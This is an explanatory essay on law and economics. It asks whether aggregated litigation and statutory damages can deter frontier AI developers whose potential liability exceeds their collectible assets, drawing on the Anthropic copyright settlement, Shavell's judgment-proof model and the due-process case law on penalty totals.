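# Can class actions and mass torts deter frontier AI developers when the maximum penalty exceeds what the firm is worth?

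## The question, and why a penalty can be too large to work

In the United States, people harmed by the same company can combine their claims, so that the company answers to thousands or even millions of claimants at about the same time. Procedures that allow this are called aggregated litigation. They compensate victims and give companies a reason to avoid causing harm, an effect known as deterrence.

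Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a growing number of lawsuits. In the largest settlement so far, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. By the arithmetic in Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a jury could have awarded more than $70 billion. A federal judge approved the deal in July 2026 and rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Several appeals have followed.

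Anthropic therefore agreed to pay about 2% of what it might have owed. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the legal threat was an effective deterrent, because deterrence depends on how the payment compares with the harm and on how much the company could have paid at all. The low percentage could suggest that the threat was mostly empty and that developers can plan on paying a small fraction of their potential liability. But the $1.5 billion payment was vastly more than the price of the books, which could also suggest that the threat was effective.

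### How separate claims become one large one

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group, and the result binds every member who does not opt out. Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* gives the example of a company that costs a million consumers $30 each. No sensible person would go to court over $30, so the company would keep the $30 million. A single suit for the whole group makes the case worth a lawyer's time.

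It also puts the lawyers in charge of the case. Specialist firms pay the costs and hope to recover them from a share of the winnings; in the Anthropic case they sought up to a quarter of the settlement fund. Most of the people they represent have too little at stake to supervise them, and a firm may prefer a quick settlement with a good fee to a long fight. A judge must therefore find any settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate", and class members may object first. Few objections succeed, and the judge in the Anthropic case overruled all 53 (Pawlak 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*).

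Class actions suit injuries that are nearly identical. Illnesses and deaths rarely are, since each victim has a different medical history and a different loss, so lawyers usually handle them as a mass tort, in which courts manage many individual suits over the same product or event together without merging them. In the federal system, a panel of judges can send all the cases to one court for the stages before trial, a process called multidistrict litigation. The court may hold a few "bellwether" trials, whose verdicts show both sides roughly what the remaining cases are worth, and the lawyers then negotiate an overall settlement. Each plaintiff decides whether to accept it. Those who refuse can still go to trial individually, unlike class members who missed the opt-out deadline. Few cases reach trial, however, since more than 90% of centralised mass-tort cases end on a motion or in a settlement,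 according to Stanford Law School's *Facilitating and Structuring Settlements*.

A state attorney general sues in the state's name, often under a consumer-protection statute that sets a penalty for each violation, and can count every affected resident without finding or signing up any of them. The attorney general decides whether to settle, and residents usually have no vote and no class to opt out of. Some of the money may go to the state instead of the residents. Offices from dozens of states often negotiate together, though each chooses whether to sign.

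All of these procedures raise the total a company faces, partly because they bring in claims that nobody would have filed alone. The total rises most where a statute fixes a sum per violation, since every new claimant adds the full sum. Anthropic objected to the class action against it for this reason, citing "ruinous statutory damages" of $150,000 for each of five million books, though the final list held fewer than half a million. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Judge William Alsup answered that binding precedent forbade him to refuse a class on the ground that the liability was enormous. Otherwise a company could protect itself by copying more. Anthropic then told the appeals court that the ruling put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal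 of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

Both arguments have merit. A company that copies five million books should face at least as great a threat as one that copies five. But a defendant with a good defence may be unable to risk a trial.

### What a court can award

Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, such as a hospital bill, lost earnings or the value of a burned house. They are the natural benchmark for deterrence because they make a company pay the full amount of the losses it caused, and no more.

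Statutory damages are a sum per violation that the law fixes in advance, and a claimant can receive them without proving actual loss. US copyright law ordinarily allows $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Legislators use such sums where the loss is real but hard to measure, or too small to justify a suit. Class actions also address the second problem, by combining claims that are too small to bring alone. A $750 minimum makes it a little more worthwhile for one person to sue. Half a million people in a class action no longer need that incentive, but the minimum still applies to each of them, so the total can bear little relation to the actual loss.

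Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish malicious or reckless conduct and to discourage others from repeating it.

The theoretical maximum is the highest award the law allows if the plaintiffs win everything. For statutory damages, it is usually the top rate times the number of violations. For example, 482,460 books come to about $72 billion at the top rate of $150,000 each, but only about $360 million at the bottom rate. The settlement ratio, which is the amount paid divided by the theoretical maximum, therefore depends heavily on a top rate that a jury might never have applied.

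### How the prospect of paying should change conduct

The economic argument for liability assumes that a company weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected liability payments it would avoid. The expected payment is the probability of having to pay times the amount.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $40 million testing programme would cut that chance to 5%. The programme is worth its cost because it saves other people $50 million on average. If the developer must pay for all the damage it causes, its expected payment falls by the same $50 million, so it buys the programme without being ordered to.

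If only half the victims sue, the programme saves the developer just $25 million, so the developer does not buy it. The result is underdeterrence, meaning that the firm takes less care than would be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. Doubling the damages restores the original incentive, because the half who sue then collect $1 billion between them. This is one of the better arguments for damages that exceed the harm.

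If the developer again faces full liability, with every victim suing, but has only $500 million to pay with, the programme still saves it only $25 million, and it still does not buy. This time doubling the damages has no effect, because the developer already cannot pay the original $1 billion.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) sets out this point, using "judgment-proof" to describe anyone who can't pay the full damages for which they are liable. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it has only $100 million to lose.

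The owners do not ordinarily have to pay the rest of the bill, because under limited liability shareholders lose only what they invested. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, but a judgment that bankrupted Anthropic would not normally entitle the winning plaintiffs to Amazon's money. The rule lets people invest in companies they do not run. It also means that a disaster can cause losses that neither the company nor its backers pay for.

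### Firm value, cash and collectible assets

It is hard to say how much a developer can pay. Commentary on the Anthropic case often measured this by the company's value. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors, cited the law professor Edward Lee's phrase "business-ending liability", and Wolters Kluwer attributed the settlement to the danger of "owing more money than your company is worth".

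Firm value is what investors think the whole company is worth. For a young AI developer, most of that value rests on future profits, which a claimant cannot seize. Cash is what the company has in the bank, and it has to cover salaries and computing bills as well as judgments. A winning plaintiff needs to know the firm's collectible assets, which are what a claimant could obtain from the firm, its insurers and others with a duty to pay, after creditors with better claims have been paid. For example, a lender that took the company's equipment as security gets the equipment first. Insurance can lift collectible assets above cash, and secured debt can push them below it.

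The gap between these figures is probably wide for AI developers. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that AI companies are paying legal costs from venture funds and insurance because they were sued before they became profitable, and that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need. Even the $1.5 billion settlement is payable in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

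Another problem with using firm value as a yardstick is that investors set it before the disaster, and the disaster changes it. Suppose they value a developer at $100 billion, and one of its systems then brings down a power grid, leaving it with a $30 billion debt. At the old valuation, it could pay the debt three times over. But customers are now cancelling, regulators are asking whether the model should stay on the market, and investors decide that the business is worth only $20 billion before subtracting the debt. The company cannot sell new shares to cover the judgment, because the buyers' money would go straight to the claimants without making the business worth more.

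If the business had still been worth $60 billion, it could have raised the money, so good prospects do increase what a firm can pay. But the events that produce the largest judgments are also the most likely to damage those prospects.

In the same example, the owners lost $80 billion when confidence collapsed, and they would have lost it even if nobody had sued. The prospect of that loss may make them careful, perhaps more careful than any court could. But that incentive comes from the market, and it will be weak where the public never connects the harm to the company. Litigation can threaten only the value the company has left after the collapse.

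### When the penalty exceeds the harm, and when the harm exceeds the firm

"The penalty is more than the firm is worth" can describe two quite different situations.

In **case A**, the penalty exceeds both the harm and the firm's value. This happens under copyright and privacy statutes when a fixed sum per violation is multiplied by a very large number of violations. In **case B**, the harm exceeds what the firm can pay, as it would after a catastrophe.

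A little notation helps. Let *H* be the harm, *D* the damages that the law allows, *W* the firm's collectible assets, and *q* the probability that a firm which causes the harm ends up paying. If claimants press their claim to the limit, a firm that has caused the harm can expect to pay

*q* × min(*D*, *W*)

because it pays the damages or everything it has, whichever is less. Deterrence is adequate when this is at least *H*.

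Suppose a developer has $10 billion in collectible assets. In case A, it does $100 million of harm and the law allows a $70 billion penalty. Claimants could never collect $60 billion of that, but the $10 billion they could collect is a hundred times the harm, so the threat is adequate as long as the firm expects to pay at least one time in a hundred. In case B, the same developer causes damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, puts at $125 billion. Even if the firm is certain to pay, it pays eight cents for each dollar of harm. Friedman also compares the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion. For harm on that scale, the firm would pay less than a tenth of a cent per dollar.

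So failing to collect the whole penalty does not necessarily mean underdeterrence in case A, but it does in case B. A larger award cannot help in that case, and the only remedies are more money behind the firm or some control that works before the accident.

Case A has its own problems. Most claims settle, so the firm usually pays a settlement, which may be far below *W*. Whether the settlement still covers the harm depends on what counts as harm. If each author in the Anthropic case lost one $30 sale, the total loss was about $14 million and the settlement was roughly a hundred times that. If each lost a $5,000 licence fee, the loss was $2.4 billion, which is more than the settlement. Marginal deterrence, the extra cost a firm faces for doing further harm, also disappears once the penalty exceeds what the firm can pay. A company that has copied enough books to ruin itself risks nothing more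 by copying another million. An oversized threat can also deter too much. Wolters Kluwer expects some AI companies to avoid court by buying licences they do not strictly need.

Collectible assets, rather than valuation, determine which case a developer is in. A developer that investors value at $300 billion, but from which claimants could collect only $15 billion, is in case B if it causes $40 billion of harm, even though its valuation is more than seven times that harm.

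## Economic models of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm that could not pay for a disaster would still lose what it has, so it has a reason to be careful. Economists have modeled how much weaker that reason is than for a firm that could pay in full. Most of this work builds on Shavell's 1986 model.

### How much care a firm takes

Shavell considers a firm whose activity can cause one kind of accident, which the victims can do nothing to prevent. If it happens, the harm is a fixed sum, *H*. The firm chooses how much care to take, *x*, counted in dollars. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The best choice for everyone taken together minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

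*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*

Under a rule of strict liability, a firm owes compensation for every accident it causes, whether or not it was careless. But it cannot pay more than its collectible assets, *W*, so it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*W*, *H*)

If *W* is at least as large as *H*, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care. If *W* is smaller, the firm takes too little care, and the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes. A firm with almost no assets takes none.

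A hypothetical developer has $200 billion in collectible assets and could cause an accident that does $500 billion of harm. Spending $3 billion on testing and security would cut the probability of the accident from 1% to 0.2%.

| | No programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $5bn | $1bn |
| Total cost to society, including the programme | $5bn | $4bn |
| Firm's expected payment | $2bn | $0.4bn |
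| Total cost to the firm, including the programme | $2bn | $3.4bn |

The programme is worth having because it costs $3 billion and averts $4 billion of expected harm. But it saves the firm only $1.6 billion, so the firm skips it, as shareholders who cared only about money would want.

A firm would buy the programme if its assets, *W*, were at least $375 billion, because cutting the chance of losing them by 0.8 percentage points would then be worth at least the $3 billion cost. This threshold is below the $500 billion harm because the programme costs less than the $4 billion of expected harm it prevents. If the programme cost $1 billion, a firm with $125 billion would buy it. At $3.9 billion, it would still be just worthwhile for society, but only a firm with at least $487.5 billion would buy it. As a firm's assets shrink, it therefore gives up the barely worthwhile precautions first and keeps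 the cheap, effective ones longer.

Most firms can vary their spending on care more finely than this. Society gains from more spending until an extra dollar averts only a dollar of expected harm. The developer with $200 billion stops when an extra dollar would still avert $2.50 of expected harm.

Shavell's model also covers whether a firm takes the risk at all. The developer expects to pay $2 billion if it skips the programme, so it will launch any product that would earn more than that, even though the expected harm is $5 billion.

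The model leaves out *q*, the probability that claimants succeed. If they succeed only half the time, the programme saves even a fully solvent firm only $2 billion, so no firm buys it. Doubling the damages would restore the incentive to buy it only for firms with at least $750 billion to lose.

### Why a negligence rule does better

Under a negligence rule, the firm owes compensation only if it took less care than the law required. If the courts would expect a careful developer to buy the $3 billion programme, a developer that buys it owes nothing, even if the accident still happens.

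The programme is worth more to the firm under negligence than under strict liability. It cuts the chance of having to pay from 1% to 0.2% under strict liability, and to zero under negligence. Under negligence the firm saves an expected 1% of its assets, so it buys the programme once it has $300 billion in assets, instead of $375 billion. Shavell credits this point to a 1983 article by Summers.

Negligence has a greater advantage over strict liability when a precaution leaves a lot of risk behind. If a $2 billion programme cut the probability of harm only to 0.5%, a firm would have to be worth $400 billion to have a financial reason to buy it under strict liability, but $200 billion under negligence. In the original example, though, the developer worth $200 billion skips the programme under either rule.

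Negligence also requires courts to determine how much care was due, which is hard when the technology is new and the developer knows far more about it than anyone else. A careful developer pays nothing for the remaining $1 billion of expected harm, so it may launch products that aren't worth the risk. The rule also doesn't help where liability doesn't depend on fault, as in copyright infringement.

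### When further harm costs the firm nothing

Shavell's model assumes an accident of fixed size, but a company can copy any number of books. Investors valued Anthropic at about $183 billion when it settled. At the maximum damages of $150,000 a work, a firm worth that much would owe its entire value after copying about 1.22 million works. Marginal deterrence is zero beyond that point, so if the firm had downloaded five million books, it would have lost nothing more by taking the last 3.78 million.

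The assets claimants can collect set a lower ceiling on what a firm would pay. If they could collect $15 billion, damages of $150,000 a work would reach that ceiling after 100,000 works, while the statutory minimum of $750 a work would not reach it until 20 million. Past the ceiling, copying more works adds nothing to what the firm would pay. A legislature that wants a firm to stop at a million books rather than go on to five million may therefore do better with a lower rate.

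However, the amount a firm expects to pay may not track statutory damages. The Anthropic settlement came to roughly $3,100 for each work on the list. If developers expect to settle at a price per work, each additional work still adds to what they pay, even when the theoretical maximum already exceeds their assets.

Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, found that criminal fines have the same limit. A firm that weighs only the expected gain and loss will commit a crime unless the fine multiplied by the chance of conviction exceeds the gain. If a crime would bring in $1 million and the chance of conviction is 25%, the fine has to be more than $4 million. If the chance is 8%, the fine has to be more than $12.5 million, which a company with only $10 million cannot pay. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". Courts cannot threaten the corporation with prison instead, as they can a person who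 has no money.

In the $500 billion accident, the developer gains $3 billion by skipping the programme and raises its chance of having to pay by 0.8 percentage points. By Coffee's arithmetic, the penalty must therefore reach $375 billion to deter it, which is also the level of assets at which the firm would take care under strict liability in Shavell's model.

Shavell's and Coffee's approaches require different penalties when the wrongdoer gains more than the victim loses. In Shavell's model, a penalty equal to the harm is enough, because a firm whose gain exceeds the harm ought to go ahead. Coffee was writing about crimes, which are meant to be prevented altogether, so the penalty has to exceed the gain. Which test suits the copying of books depends on whether one thinks a developer should be able to take them and pay afterwards.

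Coffee thought the deterrence trap would arise more often with safety and environmental offences than with price-fixing, because a conspiracy among several companies tends to leak, while people harmed by a dangerous product often never learn what hurt them. He also considered whether a firm could borrow to pay a fine or pay it in instalments. He thought banks would hesitate to lend to a newly convicted company, and that delaying payment would reduce the fine's real value unless the court charged a high rate of interest.

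### Precautions that cost money

For simplicity, Shavell assumes that taking care requires effort but not money, so a firm that takes more care has just as much money left to pay claimants. This assumption fits a driver who pays attention to the road better than it fits a company that spends billions on testing.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) found that a firm near bankruptcy may take too much care if spending on care reduces the assets left to pay damages. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains why. If a firm would lose everything in an accident, each dollar it spends on care beforehand is a dollar that claimants cannot collect. In effect, the victims bear part of the cost of care, and their share rises with the probability of an accident.

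A poorer firm can take more care than a richer one. Suppose a firm with $100 million faces a 50% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, and could cut the chance to 40% by spending $11 million. The precaution costs more than the $10 million of expected harm it averts, but the firm would still buy it. Without the precaution, the firm expects to lose $50 million. With it, the firm spends $11 million and has a 40% chance of losing the remaining $89 million, for an expected total of $46.6 million. A firm with $1 billion would not buy the precaution, because it would have to pay the full $100 million after an accident either way.

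Beard's effect almost vanishes when accidents are rare. For the developer facing a $500 billion disaster, the chance of an accident after taking care is 0.2%, so the discount on a $3 billion programme is $6 million. This lowers the assets needed under strict liability from $375 billion to $374.25 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an analysis of whether insurers could make AI developers safer, also concludes that the effect offers little protection against catastrophes.

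The discount could matter more in a copyright dispute that a developer will probably lose, but it would not necessarily lead to better behaviour, because it applies to anything the firm buys. A developer that expects claimants to take whatever money is left has as much reason to spend it on a larger model as on licences or filters.

The ranking of legal rules may also change when firms pay for care in cash. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that firms then take more care under strict liability than under negligence, which reverses Shavell's ranking. Miceli and Segerson also assume that firms pay in cash, but find that firms start taking the right amount of care at lower asset levels under negligence than under strict liability. Part of the disagreement may come from the overspending that Beard identified, since a firm that takes more care in these models is not necessarily taking the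 right amount. In the $500 billion example, the ranking does not change because the threshold under negligence stays at $300 billion.

In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) find that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes can overspend only on precautions that make an accident less likely. It spends nothing on precautions that only limit the damage.

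Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on a system that quickly shuts down a misbehaving model, limiting the harm from an accident to $300 billion instead of $500 billion. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the system averts $2 billion of expected harm. A developer with $200 billion gains nothing from building it, because an accident would take everything it has either way. A developer with $350 billion could pay for the smaller disaster in full, but it still wouldn't build the system, because it expects to lose $3.5 billion without it and $4 billion with it, including the cost of building it. The system would be worth building only for a developer with more than $400 billion.

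That developer may also overspend on prevention. Without the shutdown system, it has $350 billion at stake in an accident instead of $300 billion, so it spends more on avoiding accidents than would make sense if it also contained them.

This is probably the most worrying result in the literature when applied to AI developers. Monitoring, emergency shutdown and help for victims in the first hours work mainly by limiting damage, and a firm in case B has the least financial reason to pay for them.

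### What owners and managers could lose

In these models, a firm can lose only the assets that claimants could seize, but its owners may have more at stake. Evans and Gilpatric, whose 2017 article Trout discusses, point out that the owners of an insolvent firm also lose its future profits, whether the firm closes or its creditors take it over. This gives the owners a reason to keep the firm solvent that Shavell's formula omits.

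The difference can be large for a company whose value comes mostly from expected future profits. Suppose claimants could collect only $15 billion from a developer, but its owners think the business is worth $400 billion. On Shavell's account, the $3 billion programme reduces the owners' expected loss by $120 million. If a lawsuit would cost them the whole business, the programme reduces their expected loss by $3.2 billion, which is more than its price, so they buy it.

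A high valuation can deter a firm even though claimants could never collect that amount. But the owners lose everything once the firm is insolvent, so they still have no reason to limit the damage beyond that point. Deterrence also weakens if they expect to keep part of the business after a bankruptcy, or if they expect the government to rescue a company it considers too important to fail. In case A, a high valuation can make the threat much too strong, because a copyright judgment could put $400 billion at risk over a far smaller harm.

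A firm can also fail because it runs out of money or customers. Evans and Gilpatric find that a firm may take more care than is efficient when lawsuits are the main danger, but takes less care than Shavell's model predicts when the main danger is poor profits, because every dollar spent on safety brings commercial failure closer. Trout puts the AI start-ups in the second group. They were making large losses in 2025 and depended on investors who expected rapid growth.

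Competition between developers makes the problem worse. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm might prefer that all of them were careful, but a firm that diverts computing power and money to safety on its own risks losing ground to those that don't. The loss from delaying a release can easily exceed the liability avoided. If the $3 billion programme held up a release and raised the chance of losing the market to a rival by one percentage point, that would cost the owners of the $400 billion business another $4 billion, more than the $3.2 billion in liability that the programme saves them.

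A higher valuation would not strengthen deterrence, because it raises what the firm would lose if ruined by a lawsuit and what it would lose if ruined by a competitor in the same proportion. The firm gains from a precaution only if it lowers the chance of ruin by a lawsuit more than it raises the chance of ruin by a competitor. A rule that delayed every developer equally would remove most of the risk from competitors, which a damages award against one developer cannot do.

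Competition rewards some kinds of safety. For example, Trout notes that chatbots put off customers by stating false things as fact, so a developer that solved this would gain an advantage. But customers cannot see a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Trout argues that developers neglect such risks, citing press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI disbanding its team working on the control of superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence shows that safety sometimes lost out to other goals, but not how much of that was due to competition or whether the same firms would have behaved differently with more to lose in court.

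All these calculations treat the firm as one person who decides in its interest, an assumption Coffee doubted. He described a middle manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target, and who could meet the target by breaking a rule, with a 40% chance that the company would be convicted. The company would not want to take that risk, but the manager might, because he would bear the dismissal himself, while the company would bear most of the consequences of a conviction.

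Economists reply that a company can monitor its staff and punish those who expose it to liability. Coffee answered that a company has little reason to watch its staff closely if no fine can hurt it enough, so the deterrence trap also weakens supervision inside the firm. He also cited experiments in which business people made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, although he noted that other scholars had criticized this research.

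Deterrence also requires the people running the firm to take small probabilities seriously. A 1% chance of disaster matters in the model because the firm multiplies it by a very large loss. Trout reviews psychological research finding that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and adds that founders of young companies tend to be optimists. If a founder treats a 1% risk as zero, the penalty will not deter them, whatever its size or the size of the firm.

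### Are frontier developers judgment-proof?

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, had argued in earlier papers that judgment-proofness was the main flaw in developers' incentives. He changed his mind after comparing the developers' finances with a hypothetical $20 billion liability.

Using mid-2025 figures, Trout finds it very unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, because most of what they own is software and know-how, and their staff could leave. Anthropic and OpenAI fall in between. Trout thinks OpenAI would be unlikely to have the cash on hand, but that both might be able to raise it from investors. He considers Elon Musk's xAI more likely to be able to pay than its revenue would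 suggest, because it has a very rich backer and may own valuable chips.

This conclusion rests heavily on the $20 billion. Trout chose that sum because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, and he deliberately did not estimate how much harm an AI system could do. The figure is sensible for a study of insurance, but it makes the test mild. For the $500 billion accident, a company with net assets in the hundreds of billions could fall on either side of the $300 billion and $375 billion thresholds, and no such company could pay for a pandemic.

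For OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer also depends on whether investors would put in new money after a disaster. Trout acknowledges that they might rush to sell instead, which could push OpenAI into bankruptcy. He used valuations from early 2025, of $300 billion for OpenAI and about $60 billion for Anthropic. Higher valuations would make the test easier to pass only if they held up after the accident. Similarly, limited liability means that claimants against xAI could collect from Musk's fortune only if he chose to contribute it.

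Trout has another reason for thinking that judgment-proofness matters less than the race. His instinct is that neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident.

That is a plausible guess about two people. If it is right, it has wider implications than Trout draws from it. A developer that would ignore $80 billion set aside for victims would presumably also ignore an $80 billion judgment that it could afford to pay. The threat of damages would then be weak against rich developers as well as poor ones, and the case for liability would depend more on what insurers, courts or rivals could make a developer do before an accident than on what it would pay afterwards.

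## How law and bargaining shrink the maximum before anyone pays

Shavell and Coffee treat the penalty as a known sum. In a real lawsuit, nobody knows the amount until the end, and the theoretical maximum is only the highest possible amount. Judges, juries and bargaining between the parties reduce that maximum in stages. Some of these cuts weaken deterrence, while others only remove an excess.

### Counting the claims

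Statutory damages of $150,000 for each of the more than seven million books that Anthropic downloaded would have totaled over $1 trillion. Judge Alsup limited the class to books with a standard catalogue number and a timely US copyright registration, which left 482,460 works and a maximum of about $72 billion. Without registration, an author still has copyright but cannot claim statutory damages, according to Wolters Kluwer.

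A state attorney general has no class to define, so the parties argue instead over what counts as one violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, a jury found in September 2026 that 26 statements about privacy, hate speech and other matters were misleading. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The jury multiplied the statements by their potential audience and arrived at more than 43 million violations, in a state of 2.1 million people (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). That made the maximum about $219 billion. It would have been $130,000 if each statement had counted once, and $7 billion if each of the state's 1.4 million active Facebook users had counted once.

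### Winning the case and choosing the rate

A class can also lose. Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge Alsup ruled that it covered training a model on lawfully acquired books but not keeping pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case with very similar facts, another judge treated downloading pirated books as part of the training, which he found to be fair use. If the appeals court had preferred his reasoning, the authors suing Anthropic might have received nothing.

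If the plaintiffs win, a judge or jury may still have to choose the penalty per violation. New Mexico asked for a total of $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta argued for $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. Judge Francis Mathew found that the violations justified the full $219 billion but set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, as Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Because $5,000 per violation is a ceiling, a judge can choose a lower amount without declaring anything unconstitutional.

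### When the total violates due process

Some statutes don't give judges that choice. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act gives people at least $500 for each illegal automated call they receive. A judge can award less only by finding that the total violates due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary deprivation of property.

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Williams* (1919). A railway had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and each won a $75 penalty, about 114 times her loss. The Court held that a legislature may fit a penalty to the public wrong instead of the private loss, and that a penalty fails only if it is plainly unreasonable and so harsh that it bears no proportion to the wrong. The Court upheld the $75 penalties, partly because a railway has "numberless opportunities" to overcharge.

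That reasoning fits the economics of deterrence, in which a higher penalty makes up for victims who never sue. A class action includes nearly every victim, so a large multiple is much less necessary.

In *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit extended the 1919 test from the single penalty to the total. The court hears federal appeals from California and other western states, so its rulings bind the federal courts where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. ViSalus, a seller of weight-loss products, had used recorded calls to win back former customers. A jury counted 1,850,440 illegal calls, which came to $925 million at the minimum of $500 per call, although the plaintiffs could not put a figure on any loss. The trial judge had held that he did not have to consider the total.

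The appeals court disagreed. A lawful sum per violation can add up to an unlawful total, it held, if the result goes far beyond what the statute's aims of compensation, deterrence and punishment could justify. Trial judges should consider:

- the award to each plaintiff and the total award
- the nature and persistence of the violations, and whether they were substantive or technical
- the defendant's culpability
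- awards in similar cases
- the other circumstances of the case

The judges stressed that a total would fail this test "only very rarely" if the sum per violation was lawful.

The list does not include the defendant's ability to pay, although a judge might consider it among the other circumstances. So a developer cannot count on relief just because a judgment would ruin it. The doctrine is aimed at case A, where the penalty exceeds the harm, and offers little to a firm in case B, whose victims are asking for their actual losses.

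Later rulings have left the size of the cut open. *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* (Klotz, 2024) describes a further ruling in the ViSalus case that avoided deciding whether $925 million was too much. A dispute over Joint Juice, a drink that Premier Nutrition advertised as good for the joints, did produce a specific figure. New York customers had spent about $1.5 million on the drink, but the class asked for $91 million because state law set minimum damages of $50 under one section and $500 under another.

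In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation*, Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California awarded the class $8.3 million. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit told him to reconsider the award using the *Wakefield* factors. The class then asked for $83 million, based on the $500 minimum alone, but in March 2025 he awarded $8.3 million again. He rejected the argument that Premier and its parent company were too rich for that sum to deter them, because it was more than five times what customers had spent.

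Judge Seeborg found almost no guidance on how far to cut. The plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that they knew of no reason why any particular figure below $83 million would be wrong. Seeborg cited a 2019 decision in which the Eighth Circuit approved $10 a call instead of the $500 minimum without explaining the figure. A class can therefore win its whole case and receive only 2% of the statute's minimum damages.

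Other courts might not reduce the total at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that some appeals courts have suggested that a total is constitutional whenever the amount per violation is constitutional. The value of a claim may therefore depend heavily on where the plaintiffs file it.

An appeal can also reduce a judgment. Peter Ormerod, a law professor whom Knauth and Novak Jones interviewed, thought the weakest point in New Mexico's judgment was that the jury counted violations without proof that anyone had seen the statements. But an appeal could increase what Meta owes. Interest on the $25 billion runs at 15% a year, and the state's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years, so Meta would owe another $11 billion to $15 billion if it lost on every point.

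### Does certifying a class force a company to settle?

The best-known support for the view that class actions can deter such firms is Judge Richard Posner's 1995 opinion in *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer*. People with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot normally, had contracted HIV from blood products and sued the manufacturers, who had won 12 of the first 13 trials. Posner guessed that if the roughly 300 pending suits were tried separately, the companies might lose 25 of them and pay $125 million. A class of perhaps 5,000 people could instead expose them to $25 billion in liability and bankruptcy through a single jury verdict. He thought this would put them under "intense pressure to settle", and his court ordered the trial judge to undo the class.

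Much of the jump from $125 million to $25 billion comes from the class including more victims, not from pressure to settle. At one win in thirteen and $5 million a win, each claim is worth about $385,000 on average, whether 300 people sue or 5,000, and whether they sue separately or together. Deterrence requires including those victims, but the class also replaced thousands of separate trials with a single trial that would decide every claim.

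Under the simplest economic assumptions, a firm that can't pay its full liability should prefer a single trial of all the claims to thousands of separate ones. Suppose the manufacturers could pay at most $2 billion. In 5,000 separate trials, they would expect to lose about 385 and owe $1.9 billion, nearly all of which they could pay. In a single trial, they would have a one-in-thirteen chance of losing their $2 billion, an expected payment of about $154 million. So the pressure Posner described must come from losses that claimants don't receive, such as the owners' future profits and the managers' jobs. AI developers are especially exposed to that pressure because their value lies mostly in future profits.

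Posner's worry predates the modern class action. In the 1919 railway case, the Supreme Court accepted that a state violates due process if its penalties are so severe that a company cannot safely test a regulation in court. The railway lost on that point because it could have challenged the fare beforehand, with the penalties suspended. A developer, by contrast, often learns whether its copying was lawful only after the fact.

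The evidence on whether class certification forces companies to settle is mixed. Anthropic settled after winning the argument about training. It had complained of pressure to settle, but a defendant seeking an appeal has good reason to say so. ViSalus and Premier Nutrition both went to trial against certified classes. In a privacy suit over the period-tracking app Flo, Google, the analytics company Flurry and Flo itself settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Meta went to trial and lost, and its damages could run to billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). These trials show that certification doesn't always force a defendant to settle, but they don't show how many other defendants settled cases they would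 have won.

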